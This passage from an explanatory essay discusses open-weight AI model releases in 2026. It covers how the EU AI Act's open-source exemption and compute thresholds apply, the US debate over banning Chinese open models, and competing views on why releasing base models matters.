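In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these conditions. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. It may require credit to the developer and place proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety, security or fundamental rights. The developer can't charge for the model, though it can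 sell optional services alongside it.

On this reading, Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and Ergo almost certainly don't qualify, because all three require large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. Meta's ban on military use might be acceptable if it were the only restriction.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter for each training token, so a model with 55 billion active parameters, like Ergo, would exceed the threshold after about 30 trillion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion, so a developer working at this scale could easily lose the exemption even with an MIT licence.

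A release appears to count as open even if the developer withholds the base model. Article 53 requires the parameters of the released model and doesn't mention earlier checkpoints. The guidelines treat a developer's large pretraining run and any later changes the developer makes as stages in developing a single model. One could argue that this model's parameters include those of the base, but the guidelines don't require developers to publish more than one version.

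The larger gpt-oss is a useful test case because it has an Apache 2.0 licence but no public base model. Its training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Even at that rate throughout, the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. OpenAI could therefore plausibly claim the exemption for it. DeepSeek might not be able to claim it for V4 Pro, even though it reveals far more of its training by publishing base weights.

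The guidelines also make a company that modifies someone else's model responsible for it, as a rough rule, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most fine-tuning stays far below that threshold. Cursor's Composer 2, which took about three times as much computing as the model it started from, would be well above the threshold.

### The American debate over restrictions

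The United States government considered restricting open weights before 2026 and decided against it. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left developers to decide whether to release them.

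These documents were mainly about whether American companies should publish weights. In 2026 attention moved to whether Americans should be able to use Chinese ones. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, Interconnected mentioned the risk of an American ban in its headline.

In his August essay against such restrictions, Zuckerberg asked the government to remove obstacles for American developers instead, as Nolan reports. One disadvantage he named was access to training data.

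According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for a different kind of help, against large-scale distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of their models. Measures against distillation needn't restrict anyone's use of open weights, though both kinds of restriction would make things harder for Chinese developers.

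Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. He placed the decision in the six weeks before the September edition of Mozilla's report, when Meta also returned to open weights. Americans could therefore still download and host Chinese models.

A ban would have been especially hard on research with large base models. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which each have at least a trillion parameters and a public base, are Chinese. The two largest American releases of the autumn, Muse Spark Open and Ergo, could have replaced Chinese models in many products. But Meta has apparently published no base for Muse Spark Open, and the biggest American base among the releases counted earlier is the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 2024. A ban couldn't have recalled copies people had already downloaded, but it might have stopped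 universities and companies from using them.

### What people want openness for

People disagree about withholding base models partly because they value openness for different reasons. For many businesses, a model is open if they can run it where they like and adapt it, and a finished model serves both purposes well. Amazon (2026) calls Ergo "fully open-weights" and says customers want control over their AI, either by running a model on their own hardware or by customising it with their own data. Meta presents Muse Spark Open as a model people can run at home and tune further.

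This view makes the licence more important than the number of checkpoints. A hosting company gains more from Inkling's finished weights under Apache 2.0 than it would from a K3 base under Moonshot's current terms. But releasing only the finished model limits how people can adapt it. A publisher that wants a fiction model without an assistant's habits must first try to train those habits away.

The OSI wants people to be able to use a system, study it, and build something equivalent. Lambert shares this aim and reserves the term "open source" for fully open models. On this view, a developer who releases a finished model without its base withholds much of the evidence about how the model came to behave as it does.

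The base alone wouldn't satisfy this position either. DeepSeek's low audit scores show that a developer can publish weights while revealing little about how it pretrained them. A researcher who had to choose might reasonably prefer a complete account of the data to another checkpoint, since the data could explain behaviour that they could only observe from the weights. But almost no one outside the large companies could afford to rebuild a trillion-parameter base from that account, so in practice most researchers can get a base of that size only if its developer publishes it.

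Zuckerberg argues mainly against concentrated power, and Mozilla makes a similar case by comparing open models with its own history of keeping the web out of one company's control. Finished weights help a good deal with this, because a company that depends on a published model can keep running it if the developer raises its prices, changes its policies or closes its service.

Open weights without the base model do less to spread the power to decide how models behave, because everyone who builds on Muse Spark Open starts with the refusals and priorities that Meta chose. With the base model, another organisation could make those choices itself. Meta's licence also requires an agreement from the larger hosting companies, which are best placed to offer an alternative to Meta's own service. Taken at face value, Zuckerberg's argument supports publishing the base model and dropping that condition.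 Meta has so far done neither for its largest open model, though its licence leaves smaller companies free to compete.

Patience reports that Zuckerberg's letter also set out a new governance structure for Meta's releases, with an independent board. Such a board could make Meta's decisions more predictable, which would help companies that depend on its models. But Meta and a board it created would still make those decisions, so the new structure would only partly address the worry about concentration.

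People who see openness mainly as a risk start from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can act on this concern by keeping their best models closed, but doing so also protects their revenue, so their release decisions alone can't show how much safety matters to them. Researchers without a model to sell have made a similar argument. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They recommended looking for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as gradual release and special access for researchers.

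On this view, the important decision is whether to publish the finished weights, since withholding only the base model adds little protection. Someone who thinks K3.1 Pro is too good at hacking to be public should object to the release itself. If a model stays closed, researchers with special access could be given the base as well.
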